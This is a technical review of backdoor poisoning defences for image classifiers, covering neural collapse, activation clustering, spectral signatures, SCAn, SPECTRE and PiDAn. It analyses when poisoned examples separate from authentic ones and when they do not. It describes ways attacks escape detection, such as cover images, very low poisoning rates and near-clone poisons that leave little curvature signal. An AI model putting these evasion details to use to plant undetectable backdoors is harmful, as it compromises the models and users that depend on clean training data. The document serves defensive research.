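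The objective does not determine whether poisoned examples are separated from authentic ones within a class. It depends on each class only through the matrix $ZZ^\top$, which adds up the contributions of all its examples. In the arrangement with two planes, suppose half of one class is poisoned. $\Delta R$ is 0.85 whether the authentic examples all lie on one axis of the plane and the poisoned ones on the other, or the two groups are mixed evenly across both axes.

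### Classes inside a class

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether representations keep information about the input after collapse. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained a ResNet-18 on the new labels. By the usual measures, the network collapsed to five symmetric clusters. But within each cluster, images of the same original class stayed closer together than images of different ones. Two-dimensional maps of the representations showed two separate clumps per label, and this structure remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

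To measure how much information survived, Yang and colleagues made such a map for each merged class with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, and used k-means to split it into two groups. They then trained a linear classifier on the original representations with the ten reconstructed labels. It classified over 93% of test images into the correct original class, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. They used the original labels only at the end, to decide which reconstructed group to call cats and which ships.

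This contradicts the merging prediction for a standard network. A label that covers both cats and ships resembles a target class that contains both real speed-limit signs and doctored stop signs. But the two cases differ in three ways, each of which makes the doctored signs harder to detect.

The merged classes were the same size and Yang and colleagues knew there were two of them, whereas a defender may face 50 poisoned examples among 1,000 authentic ones, or none at all. Their network could also keep all ships together, because every ship in the training set had the label "cat and ship". In a poisoned dataset, most stop signs keep the label "stop", and the network has to separate the ones with the trigger, a sticker, from the rest. The separated images may not remain as distinct from speed-limit signs as ships are from cats.

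How well a network separates the classes within a group also depends on how similar they are. CIFAR-100 has official groups of related classes, and a network trained with these groups as labels separated only some of the members. Bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but stood apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains, and crabs overlapped with lobsters. When Yang and colleagues grouped the classes at random, the members separated much more clearly. Poisoned images might therefore leave weaker traces if they come from a source class that resembles the target class.

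Yang and colleagues found the structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength varied with the learning rate and weight decay. They also found that structure from the input appeared early in training and the effect of the labels came later. If poisoned examples behave the same way, a defender who controls the training could look for them in an earlier snapshot of the network.

The paper also proves a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. The inputs come from four round clusters with perpendicular means, and two clusters share each label. After a set number of training steps, two examples from the same cluster have much closer representations than two examples from different clusters with the same label. However, the proof requires the cube root of the input dimension to be far larger than the number of examples. With only 100 examples, the inputs would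 need far more than a million dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 dimensions each. The theorem also covers only one point in training, so the evidence that the structure persists comes from the experiments.

### Collapse measures in backdoored networks

Merged classes only imitate a backdoor, but Gu and colleagues measured neural collapse in networks with real ones. They hypothesised that a backdoor disrupts collapse because a rule that sends any input to one class is inherently asymmetric. Their measure of within-class spread, which is zero at full collapse, gave these values on CIFAR-100 and on GTSRB, the German traffic-sign dataset. The poisoning rate is the share of each non-target class that they altered and moved to the target class.

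| Poisoning rate | GTSRB | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1567 | 0.8917 |
| 1% | – | 0.9165 |
| 5% | 1.3484 | 0.8830 |
| 10% | 2.2541 | – |
| 20% | 5.0615 | – |

On GTSRB, the spread increases 32-fold. Gu and colleagues write that collapse was significantly weaker in the backdoored networks on CIFAR-100, but the numbers do not support this, since the spread rises slightly at 1% and falls below the clean value at 5%. They saw no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

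The measure does include the poisoned examples. Gu and colleagues add them to the target class before they compute its mean and covariance. If a share $p$ of the class is poisoned, its total variance is

$$(1-p)V_a + pV_p + p(1-p)g^2 ,$$

where $V_a$ and $V_p$ are the variances of the authentic and poisoned examples around their own means and $g$ is the distance between those means. Only the last term reflects a difference in position between the groups. The published measure combines all three terms and averages over every class, so a larger value could come from a gap between poisoned and authentic examples, from looser groups, or from classes with no poison in them.

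Another of their measures suggests that unpoisoned classes did contribute on GTSRB. It gives the share of training images on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagree, weighting each class equally. GTSRB has 43 classes, so if the two disagreed on every image of the target class and on no others, the value would be 1/43, or 0.023. The reported values are 0.0691 at a 10% poisoning rate and 0.1680 at 20%, so the disturbance at 20% must affect at least eight classes. The 32-fold increase in spread is therefore poor evidence that poisoned and authentic examples of the target class lie apart.

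Class sizes complicate the comparison further. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. At a 5% poisoning rate, each of the 99 other classes loses about 25 images to the target class, which grows to about 2,975 images, 83% of them poisoned. Gu and colleagues found that the relative variation in the lengths of the classifier's weight vectors rose with more poison, from 0.0089 in the clean network to 0.0527 at 5%. Theory predicts equal lengths only for classes of equal size, so the imbalance alone could explain some of this increase. Training a clean network with the same class sizes would have shown how much.

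Gu and colleagues also used the symmetric geometry to repair a poisoned network. They replaced the last layer's weights with a random symmetric set and retrained the other layers on clean images, equal in number to 5% of the training data. This cut the attack success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet from 95.06% to 2.85%. In a related test, they fixed a symmetric last layer before training on poisoned data, and the attack still succeeded on 90.65% of triggered images. They read the slightly lower rate as support for their view that backdoors and neural collapse are incompatible, but the attack's success shows that a backdoor can coexist with a perfectly symmetric last layer.

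### Curvature at the trigger

Granziol (2026) argues in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* that neural collapse drives every example with the target label, poisoned or not, towards the same mean. Poisoned examples then become "near-clones", which he proves can be effective while leaving almost no trace for a defender to detect in the curvature of the loss.

The proof concerns kernel ridge regression, which Granziol uses as a model of very wide networks. This method predicts a score for a new input $x$ from its similarity $k(x, x_i)$ to each training input $x_i$. Suppose $m$ poisoned examples sit close together at a point $\zeta$ with label $y_t$, and $x_0$ is a triggered test input. If the poison dominates the change at $x_0$, it shifts the score there by

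$$\Delta f = k(x_0,\zeta)\,y_t\,\frac{m}{c+k(\zeta,\zeta)\,m},$$

where $c$ is the strength of the regularisation times the size of the training set. The shift grows in proportion to $m$ at first and then levels off. The curvature that the poison adds at $x_0$ is

$$\Lambda = \frac{\lVert\nabla_x k(x_0,\zeta)\rVert^2}{k(x_0,\zeta)^2}\,(\Delta f)^2 .$$

The spike in curvature comes from the squared slope of the score, one of the two terms in the second derivative of the squared loss. Doubling the poison's effect quadruples this term. A defender can detect the spike only once it exceeds the curvature that clean data already cause at that point.

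With a similarity that falls off as $\exp(-r^2/2\ell^2)$, where $r$ is the distance between the inputs and $\ell$ a length scale, the fraction in front becomes $r^2/\ell^4$. With $\ell = 1$, $y_t = 1$, $c = 10$ and ten poisoned examples, the shift is 0.44 and the added curvature 0.049 at $r = 0.5$. At $r = 0.1$, the shift rises to 0.50 and the curvature falls to 0.0025. As $r$ approaches zero, the curvature vanishes but the attack keeps its full effect. A linear similarity does not hide the attack in this way, because its slope does not shrink when two inputs coincide.

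Granziol's theorem about such attacks concerns curvature in input space, which is how the loss bends as the pixels change. It proves nothing about the covariance of representations, which spectral signatures and the subspace detectors in the poisoning literature examine, so it does not fully support Granziol's description of the attacks as provably invisible to spectral detection methods. The step from neural collapse to low curvature is also incomplete. When the similarity is between representations, the slope depends on the distance between them and on how fast the representation changes with the pixels. A small trigger can move an image across the representation space, which suggests that this rate of change can be large.

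Granziol's experiments partly agree with the theory. In deep ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks succeeded at poisoning rates too low for the trigger to show up in the direction of greatest curvature. At some higher rates, the trigger appeared instead in the direction of second or third greatest curvature, so a defender who checked only the first would have missed it. A subtle warping trigger, by contrast, showed up in the curvature even when Granziol poisoned only 0.1% of the data.

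He also tested a defence that penalises steep slopes of the loss during training. In one comparison, he tried three penalty strengths at a 2% poisoning rate. With the strongest, the attack success rate was 6.63% and clean accuracy was 75.17% after 90 passes through the data. After 450 passes, clean accuracy had risen to 79.05%, but the attack success rate had risen to 70.68%. This result makes it hard to accept the paper's claim to have produced the first networks immune to data poisoning.

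### Triggered images near the target class

Granziol's most useful measurements for the merging prediction are of last-layer representations in a CIFAR-10 network at a 1% poisoning rate, with airplane as the target class. Adding the trigger to images from the other nine classes reduced the distances between their class means and the airplane mean from between 5.1 and 6.2 to between 1.1 and 1.8. The triggered images also formed tighter groups, with a typical distance of 1.0 to 1.7 from their own mean, compared with 2.2 for ordinary airplanes.

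Triggered images therefore occupy a compact region near the target class. Given each group's offset and spread, its images typically lie 1.5 to 2.5 from the airplane mean. For eight of the nine source classes this distance is less than 2.2, so these images are closer to the mean than most airplanes are. A detector that flags points far from the class mean would tend to discard authentic examples first.

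A detector that projects representations onto the right direction might still succeed. If the airplanes' spread of 2.2 were shared equally among 20 perpendicular directions, the standard deviation along each would be 0.49, and an offset of 1.4 along one of them would be nearly three standard deviations. If almost all the spread lay along the direction of the offset, the same 1.4 would be only about 0.6 standard deviations and the groups would overlap heavily. Granziol's figures don't show which case holds, but they do show that the trigger changes the representation of airplanes, moving their mean by 1.9, even though their correct label is already the target class.

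### Shrinking and removal

How well a defender can separate poisoned from authentic examples depends on the gap between the two groups relative to the spread within each. If two groups have means 2 apart and a standard deviation of 0.5 each, a cut-off halfway between the means separates most of the points. If all these distances shrink a hundredfold, a cut-off halfway between the new means separates the points equally well. Collapse therefore makes poisoned examples harder to detect only if the gap shrinks faster than the spread.

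In Yang and colleagues' ResNets, enough of the gap survived for clustering to recover the original classes almost perfectly. In Granziol's network, the trigger reduced the distance to the target mean to between a fifth and a third of its original value, but it reduced the spread of the nine groups only to between 0.4 and 0.9 of its original value. The gap shrank more than the spread but did not close. It disappears completely in the unconstrained features model, which leaves out the input, and perhaps in networks like Yang and colleagues' VGG. In the other trained networks, collapse makes the gap smaller. Gu and colleagues report only the total spread of a class, which is not enough to determine whether the remaining gap is large enough to use.

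## Poisoning experiments that look for separate clusters

The earliest methods for finding poisoned training examples treat a poisoned class as two groups of representations with different means. Four of them, published between 2018 and 2021, now serve mainly as baselines for newer detectors. The defender in each method trains a network on the suspect data, collects the representations of one class at one layer, and looks for a second group among them. Success depends partly on how well the defender can estimate the spread within each group.

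### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues assume that the poisoned and authentic examples in a class form two compact clusters in the last hidden layer, while an unpoisoned class forms only one. They reduce each representation to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently. This worked better than principal component analysis. They then run k-means with two clusters on the reduced representations.

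They tried this on three datasets. For handwritten digits (MNIST), they inverted a few pixels in the corner of an image and labelled it as the next digit, so an altered 3 was labelled as a 4. For US traffic signs, they reused Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg's stop-sign attack. For film reviews, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them as negative.

When 10% of each digit class was poisoned, clustering the activations correctly separated 99.97% of examples into poisoned and clean. Clustering the raw pixels reached only 58.6%, so most of the separation comes from the network. Activation clustering made no mistakes on the reviews, where 10% of the negative class was poisoned, or on the traffic signs, at poisoning rates of 15% and 33%. The traffic-sign backdoor failed when poisoned examples made up 10% or less of the target class, so the traffic-sign tests cover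 only heavy poisoning. The method also worked on a class with natural subgroups. When Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, accuracy was 99.9%.

K-means splits clean classes too, so the experiments tested three ways to decide whether a cluster is poisoned. The most reliable was to retrain the network without the cluster and then use the new network to classify the cluster's examples. The number of examples that received their given label was divided by the number that received the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones.

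The tests that need less computation gave less clear results. One flags a cluster that is much smaller than the other cluster in its class, but a clean digit class split 30/70, nearly the same split as in the warning-sign class, where the poisoned cluster held 29%. The other test uses the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other one. For the warning signs, the score was 0.09 both with and without poison.

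### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) replaces clustering with a score for each example. The method subtracts the class mean $\mu$ from the representations, finds the first principal component $v$, and scores each representation $x$ by $((x-\mu)\cdot v)^2$. The defender assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, removes one and a half times that many of the highest-scoring examples from each class, and retrains from scratch.

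To see why this can work, let $e$ be the poisoned share of the class, $\mu_a$ and $\mu_p$ the means of the authentic and poisoned examples, and $\Delta = \mu_a - \mu_p$ the gap between them. The class mean is $(1-e)\mu_a + e\mu_p$. An authentic example's offset from it is the example's offset from $\mu_a$ plus $e\Delta$. A poisoned example's offset is its offset from $\mu_p$ minus $(1-e)\Delta$. Offsets from a group's own mean average to zero, so the cross terms vanish when we square and average. The authentic group contributes $\Sigma_a + e^2\Delta\Delta^\top$ and the poisoned group $\Sigma_p + (1-e)^2\Delta\Delta^\top$, where $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_p$ are the covariances within the groups. Weighting them by $1-e$ and $e$ gives the covariance of the whole class:

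$$\Sigma = (1-e)\Sigma_a + e\Sigma_p + e(1-e)\,\Delta\Delta^\top .$$

The last term is the spectral signature, which adds variance only along the line between the two means. If it is large enough, the first principal component moves closer to that line's direction. Poisoned examples then get high scores because they lie far from the class mean, which is determined mostly by the authentic majority. The factor $e(1-e)$ is 0.09 when 10% of the class is poisoned and 0.01 when 1% is, so the signature is weak at very low poisoning rates.

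Tran and colleagues also state a condition under which the score must succeed. Suppose that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, and that $e$ is below one half. If

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{e},$$

then some threshold on $|(x-\mu)\cdot v|$ exists such that less than a share $e$ of the authentic examples lie above it and less than a share $e$ of the poisoned ones lie below it. At $e = 0.1$, the means have to be at least 7.7$\sigma$ apart. Even then, the guarantee is modest. In a class of 900 authentic and 100 poisoned examples, it allows the defender to discard up to 89 authentic examples while catching at least 91 poisoned ones.

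For larger poisoned shares, the stated constant is too small. In one counterexample, $e = 0.3$ and the representations lie on a single line. A third of the authentic examples are at −2 and the rest at 1, while a third of the poisoned examples are at 4.4 and the rest at 7.4. Each group has a variance of 2, and the means are 6.4 apart, just above the required 6.32. The class mean is 1.92, so the authentic examples at −2 are 3.92 away from it and the poisoned ones at 4.4 are only 2.48 away. A threshold high enough to keep the authentic examples at −2 therefore misses a third of the poisoned examples. A cut-off at position 3 on the line would separate the groups perfectly, but the score doesn't depend on which side of the mean a point is on.

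The method can also succeed where the condition fails, as it did in one of Tran and colleagues' experiments. They added 500 triggered car images to the 5,000 cats of CIFAR-10, and the class mean moved by 7.34. The mean moves by $e$ times the gap, and $e$ is 1/11, so the gap was about 81. The largest singular value of the centred cat representations was 1,017, which corresponds to a variance of about 207. The squared gap is about 6,500, less than half of the 13,700 that the condition requires. (If the published values are variances, as a caption suggests, the shortfall is larger.) Yet the scores of poisoned and authentic images were clearly separate. A gap of 81 is still more than five times the standard deviation of the cats in their most variable direction.

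The experiments included 18 attacks on CIFAR-10 with a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. With 250 poisoned images, the method removed all of them in nine attacks and left 57 in the worst case. With 500, it never left more than seven. After retraining, the network sent triggered images to the target class at most 1.5 percentage points more often than a clean network did. Merging cats and dogs into one class of pets did not hide the poison, and the method removed every poisoned image when pets were the target class.

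The defense also removes many clean images. With a limit of 250, the defender removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of these are clean. Fujimoto criticises treating all classes equally as wasteful when an attacker has targeted only a few. Removing these images did little harm on CIFAR-10, where test accuracy stayed at 92% to 93%.

### When the largest variance lies elsewhere

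The first principal component is useful only if the line between the means of the authentic and poisoned examples is the direction of greatest variance. Suppose both groups have a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along another, their means are 3 apart along the second axis, and 10% of the class is poisoned. The variance of the whole class along the second axis is then 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 9 = 1.81, which is still below 4. The first component therefore lies along the first axis, where the two groups look the same. In a class of 900 authentic and 100 poisoned examples, removing the 150 with the highest scores would catch about 15 poisoned examples, no more than picking at random.

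Adding more poison would not solve this, because $e(1-e)$ is at most 0.25, which limits the second variance to 3.25 at this gap. At a 10% share, the means would have to be about 5.8 apart before the first component pointed along the line between them.

Whitening fixes this problem by rescaling the data so that the authentic examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. Here it shrinks the first axis by half and leaves the second unchanged. The class now has variances of 1 and 1.81 along the two axes, so the first component points along the second axis. If both groups are normally distributed, the 150 highest scores now include about 80 of the 100 poisoned examples.

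K-means has the same weakness. In a class of 1,000 examples, separating the poisoned examples from the clean ones reduces the sum of squared distances by 810, but cutting the class in half along the first axis reduces it by about 2,550. After whitening, that cut reduces the sum by only about 640, and k-means cuts along the second axis instead.

Whitening requires the covariance of the authentic examples, but the defender has only a mixture of authentic and poisoned ones. Whitening by the mixture's covariance would set both variances to 1, so there would be no distinct first component.

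### Why poisoned examples separate

Tran and colleagues attribute the gap to the strong signal that a backdoor needs. A truck with a trigger still has wheels and a cab, which the network has learned to associate with "truck" from thousands of correctly labelled trucks. The trigger has to outweigh these features for the network to output "deer". The trigger also predicts the label very well, so training leads the network to amplify it.

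To change the prediction from "truck" to "deer", the trigger must shift the representation by a minimum distance. Suppose the score for class $k$ is $w_k\cdot h$ plus a constant, where $h$ is the representation, and "truck" leads "deer" by $m$ on the unaltered image. The shift $\delta$ must then satisfy $(w_{\text{deer}}-w_{\text{truck}})\cdot\delta > m$, so its length must be more than $m/\lVert w_{\text{deer}}-w_{\text{truck}}\rVert$. For example, if the lead is 10 and the weight difference has length 2, the shift must be longer than 5.

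This bounds the distance between triggered trucks and ordinary trucks, but a detector needs the distance between triggered trucks and authentic deer. A shift long enough to separate the triggered trucks from the ordinary ones could still place them among the authentic deer, as the unconstrained features model predicts. For the triggered trucks and authentic deer to stay apart, the network also has to keep the trigger's signal in a separate direction. Tran and colleagues offer this as an intuition, and the evidence comes from experiments.

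In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) added a trigger to 200 images from one class of German traffic signs, about 0.5% of the training set, and gave them the target label. The trigger then made the network assign 54.6% of images from all classes to the target class, although only one class had carried it in training. It had the same effect on 98.7% of images that belonged to no class, so it was nearly sufficient by itself to produce the target label. In a plot of the first two principal components, poisoned images from two source classes overlapped with each other but were separate from the authentic images.

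Chen and colleagues placed more emphasis on the features of the source class, which the network has to distinguish from the target class anyway. In their plots, poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s did lie close to the authentic ones.

An attack by Tang and colleagues helps to decide between these explanations. They added cover images, which carry the trigger but come from other classes and keep their correct labels. The trigger alone no longer predicts the target label, so the network has to combine it with features of the source class. With 2% of the training set mislabelled and another 0.1% used as cover images, the network assigned 97.0% of triggered source images to the target class, against 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. In the plot of two components, the poisoned and authentic images now mixed. If source features were the main cause of the gap, an attack that forces the network to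 use them should have preserved it. The result favours the strong-signal explanation, although two components show only a small part of the space.

### SCAn

Tang and colleagues designed their detector, SCAn, for this attack. They assume that every representation is the sum of an identity, shared by all examples of a class, and a variation, such as the lighting of a sign or the pose of a face. They also assume the variation follows the same normal distribution in every class. The defender can therefore estimate the covariance of the variation, $S$, from a small set of clean images of all classes, and avoid whitening with poisoned data.

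SCAn starts from a random split of a class into two groups. It computes the two means, finds the hyperplane that separates them best given $S$, reassigns the examples and repeats until the groups settle. It then compares how well two groups and one group fit the class, with the likelihood-ratio statistic

$$J = \sum_{i}\Big[(r_i-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(r_i-\mu) - (r_i-\mu_{g(i)})^\top S^{-1}(r_i-\mu_{g(i)})\Big],$$

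where $r_i$ is the representation of example $i$ and $\mu_{g(i)}$ is the mean of its group. If the means are ordinary averages, this simplifies to $n\,e(1-e)\,\Delta^\top S^{-1}\Delta$ for $n$ examples and a split with share $e$. That is the spectral signature again, after whitening and multiplied by the size of the class. In the two-axis example it is 810 for a class of 1,000.

Even a clean class has a nonzero $J$, since any split brings examples closer to their group's mean. Tang and colleagues therefore compare each class with the others. They flag a class if its adjusted $J$ lies more than about 7.4 scaled median deviations from the median across classes. This works only if most classes are clean.

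The main comparison used 1,376 poisoned networks trained on German traffic signs and 320 trained on CIFAR-10 for each type of attack. The false positive rates below are the shares of clean classes wrongly flagged at thresholds that catch 95% of the poisoned classes.

| Attack | Dataset | Activation clustering | SCAn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without cover images | Traffic signs | 0% | 0% |
| Without cover images | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% |
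| With cover images | Traffic signs | 77.5% | 0.15% |
| With cover images | CIFAR-10 | 21.1% | 0% |

So the gap that seemed to vanish in two principal components was still present in the full representation. Because both methods look for two groups with different means, this is strong evidence that whitening matters. Tang and colleagues did not report results for spectral signatures, which they consider a variant of activation clustering.

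SCAn also worked when it estimated covariances from a clean set only 0.3% the size of the dataset, and when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images were contaminated. But with a clean set 1% the size of the dataset, it began to miss poisoned classes when eight or more triggers targeted different classes at once.

The assumption that classes share the same variation is most plausible for faces and traffic signs, where every class undergoes similar changes of angle and light. Dogs and trucks vary in different ways, so the good results on CIFAR-10 suggest that the method tolerates some violation of this assumption. But SCAn also models the poisoned and authentic groups with the same covariance. If the two groups differ only in orientation, like two lines that cross at their common mean, then $\Delta$ and $J$ are both zero for the correct split.

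### SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) whitens representations without a clean dataset. It uses the poisoned class itself to estimate the mean and covariance of the authentic examples, with robust estimators that a minority of bad points can distort only slightly.

Such estimators need a lot of data. For normally distributed points in $d$ dimensions with a poisoned share $\varepsilon$, the theorem that Hayase and colleagues cite requires on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Their representations have 4,096 dimensions and a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 images, so they keep only the top $k$ principal components of the class before estimating. This makes the estimate workable, but the theorem's guarantee still does not apply, because even 50 dimensions and a 5% poisoned share would require about a million examples. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in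 Continual Federated Learning* later gave a theoretical justification for SPECTRE as part of a larger defence, in a simplified setting.

If $k$, the number of directions kept, is too small, the projection may discard the direction that separates the groups, but too large a $k$ brings in directions where the authentic examples are far from normally distributed. With $k$ fixed at 20, SPECTRE removed 76.5% of the poison on average and none in the worst experiment. Hayase and colleagues instead run the method for many values of $k$, whiten the class each time using the examples left after removal, and keep the value that gives the highest average outlier score. This raised the average share of poison removed to 98.2%, compared with 98.6% for the best $k$ in hindsight.

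The outlier score is a compromise between two simpler ones. The squared length of a whitened representation treats all directions alike, and dilutes a signal that lies in only one of them. The squared projection on the first component ignores poison in every other direction. SPECTRE weights the directions by

$$Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert - 1}\right),$$

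where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the whitened class, and scores each whitened representation $h$ by $h^\top Q h$ divided by the sum of the weights. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the squared length divided by $k$, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the projection. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$. In the two-axis example, the variances of 1.81 and 1 then receive weights of 54.6 and 1.

The SPECTRE paper tests its defense on CIFAR-10, with trucks as the source class and deer as the target class. The deer class has 5,000 authentic images. Some of the attacks use several triggers to spread the signature over more directions. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned training image carries one of three pixels, and the attacker combines all three at test time. The table gives the attack success rate after the flagged examples are removed and the network is retrained.

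| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| One periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |

With 125 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, the older defences made the attack stronger, because they removed authentic deer and left the poison, which raised its share of the class. Spectral signatures also failed with 250 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, although Tran and colleagues had used the method to remove most of the poison in all their attacks of that size. Both groups used CIFAR-10 and small ResNets, so the method's success must depend on details such as the trigger and the pair of classes.

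Hayase and colleagues attribute these failures to authentic examples varying much more in other directions than along the line between the means, as in the two-axis example. An experiment with parts of the method switched off supports this. Against the one-pixel attack with 250 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed 131 without whitening, 203 when it whitened by the ordinary covariance of the mixture, and 249 with the robust estimate. Ordinary whitening still helps because poisoned examples can lie unusually far from the mean even after it makes the variance equal in all directions.

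SPECTRE also found every poisoned image in nine label-consistent attacks. In these attacks, the attacker takes images of the target class, alters them so that they are hard to recognise, and adds the trigger. The trigger doesn't have to override features of another class, but the network still learns to rely on it because the rest of the image is little help in classification. In five of the nine attacks, spectral signatures found at most one poisoned image.

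The comparison favours SPECTRE in two ways. First, the clustering baseline is weaker than Chen and colleagues' method. It ran k-means on the representations, picked a cluster using information a real defender would not have, and removed a random selection of its members, so it could miss poison even in the right cluster. Second, SPECTRE, like the other two methods, was given the true number of poisoned images, which a real defender would have to guess, and removed one and a half times as many. SPECTRE identifies the target class as the one with the highest average outlier score. This was correct in every attack with a success rate above 33%, but SPECTRE picks a class even when the dataset contains no poison.

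### How the methods rank

In published comparisons, SCAn and SPECTRE outperform the two methods from 2018, mainly because they correct for the spread of the clean examples. Most of these comparisons were run by the inventors of the winning method, including Wang and colleagues, who compared their subspace detector with three of the four methods. Hayase and colleagues did not test SCAn, so their results do not show whether SCAn or SPECTRE is better.

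Independent evidence is less favourable. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation (2023)* applied SPECTRE to triggers hidden in small synthetic training sets. SPECTRE separated the poison on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but not on CIFAR-10, even though the evaluators specified which class to search. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences (2021)* reports that a related clustering method separates poisoned from authentic representations poorly when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10, much as in Hayase and colleagues' experiments. Spectral signatures remain in use despite their weaknesses, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection (2025)* adapts them to models of source code.

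### Two rays

Fujimoto describes a pattern that none of these methods was designed for. In a plot of the first two principal components, the representations of a poisoned class often form a V, with poisoned examples along one arm and authentic examples along the other. This shape would arise if each group had its own direction, which its examples activated to different degrees.

K-means handles a V badly because it tends to produce round clusters. Suppose three authentic examples lie along one arm at distances of 2, 6 and 10 from the vertex, and two poisoned ones lie at distances of 2 and 6 along another arm, at 60° to the first. K-means tries to minimize the sum of squared distances to the cluster means, which is 40 for the correct division. Moving the authentic example nearest the vertex into the poisoned group lowers the sum to 24, so the wrong division scores better. The angle around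 the vertex separates the two groups, since it is 0° for every authentic example and 60° for every poisoned one.

Fujimoto therefore converts the plot to polar coordinates and reports that this separates the two groups better than activation clustering and spectral signatures do on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Each arm of the V lies on a line through the vertex. If the vertex is the origin, the two groups occupy different one-dimensional subspaces, and a representation's direction identifies its group better than its distance from a mean does.

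## Poisoning experiments that look for different subspaces

A detector could look for different subspaces instead of different means. Wang and colleagues designed PiDAn to do this. They claim that poisoned and authentic examples can lie in different linear subspaces even when they overlap too much for clustering to separate them. PiDAn found most of the poison in their experiments, which used a lot of it. But the algebra of the method shows that it relies on a difference in means, so its success is weak evidence for separate subspaces.

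### Flat groups of unknown orientation

In Wang and colleagues' data model, each last-layer representation is a sum $x = z + e$. The part $z$ carries the information that distinguishes one kind of object from another, and it lies exactly in a low-dimensional subspace, $S_1$ for authentic examples and $S_2$ for poisoned ones. The part $e$ is noise or information that all objects share, and they assume it is perpendicular to $z$. They argue that any part of $e$ that wasn't perpendicular would help with classification and therefore belong in $z$. The perpendicularity is more a definition than a finding, since ordinary noise can also move a representation within its own class's subspace.

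The evidence comes from three pairs of source and target classes in backdoored traffic-sign networks. The flattening metric, which is near zero for flat data, was between 0.078 and 0.098 for the authentic examples and between 0.084 and 0.110 for the poisoned ones. A support vector machine (SVM), which finds the hyperplane with the widest margin between two groups, separated the authentic and poisoned examples with an accuracy of only 68% to 77%, even with the correct labels. The paper concludes from this that the groups lie in different subspaces that are "not clearly separated".

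The conclusion doesn't follow, because if both groups were random samples from one flat cloud, each would have a low flattening value and the SVM would do badly too. The metric cannot detect a difference in orientation because it uses only distances within a group, which don't change when the whole group is rotated. The SVM accuracies are also hard to interpret without the sizes of the groups. If two thirds of the examples are authentic, a classifier that labels every example authentic is right 67% of the time.

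Principal angles would test the claim directly, but Wang and colleagues report none. They write that their experiments demonstrate that PiDAn separates the groups better when the subspace it removes is closer in angle to the authentic one, but they give no angles for this either. These angles are not difficult to calculate. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports principal angles below 30° for some directions and above 70° for others, although it compares changes to a network's weights rather than representations.

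The angle between the subspaces of poisoned and authentic examples would need a baseline, because subspaces fitted to two random halves of the authentic examples would also differ slightly. To run a version of this test, a defender would fit a subspace to one half of the authentic examples and compare the residuals of the other half with those of the poisoned examples.

### How PiDAn weights the examples

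PiDAn examines one class at a time. It centres the representations with clean test images and scales each one to length one. It then computes the principal components of the class, keeps the first $k$, which together account for 95% of the variance, and makes them the columns of a matrix $P$. Next, it gives every example a weight. If the columns of $X$ are the representations and $a$ is the list of weights, PiDAn solves

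$$\max_{a^\top a = 1}\; a^\top X^\top (I - PP^\top) X a .$$

The weighted sum of the examples is $Xa$, and multiplying it by $I - PP^\top$ removes its projection onto the top $k$ components. PiDAn chooses the weights that make the remainder as long as possible. If $P$ spanned exactly the authentic subspace, authentic examples would add nothing to the remainder, so all the weight would go to poisoned examples.

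In its last two steps, PiDAn looks for two groups among the weights. For each class, it compares how well one normal distribution and a mixture of two fit the weights, and flags the class if the likelihood ratio is unusually high compared with the other classes. In a flagged class, k-means divides the weights into two clusters, and the defender discards the smaller one.

The defender doesn't know the authentic subspace, so $P$ has to be computed from the mixture of poisoned and authentic examples. Wang and colleagues argue that poisoned representations probably vary less than authentic ones, so the top components should mostly describe the authentic group. Granziol's measurements fit this assumption, since triggered images formed tighter groups than ordinary airplanes. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports results that also fit it. In networks that estimate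 gaze and head pose, the angles between the representations and the last layer's weight vectors varied much less for poisoned inputs than for benign ones.

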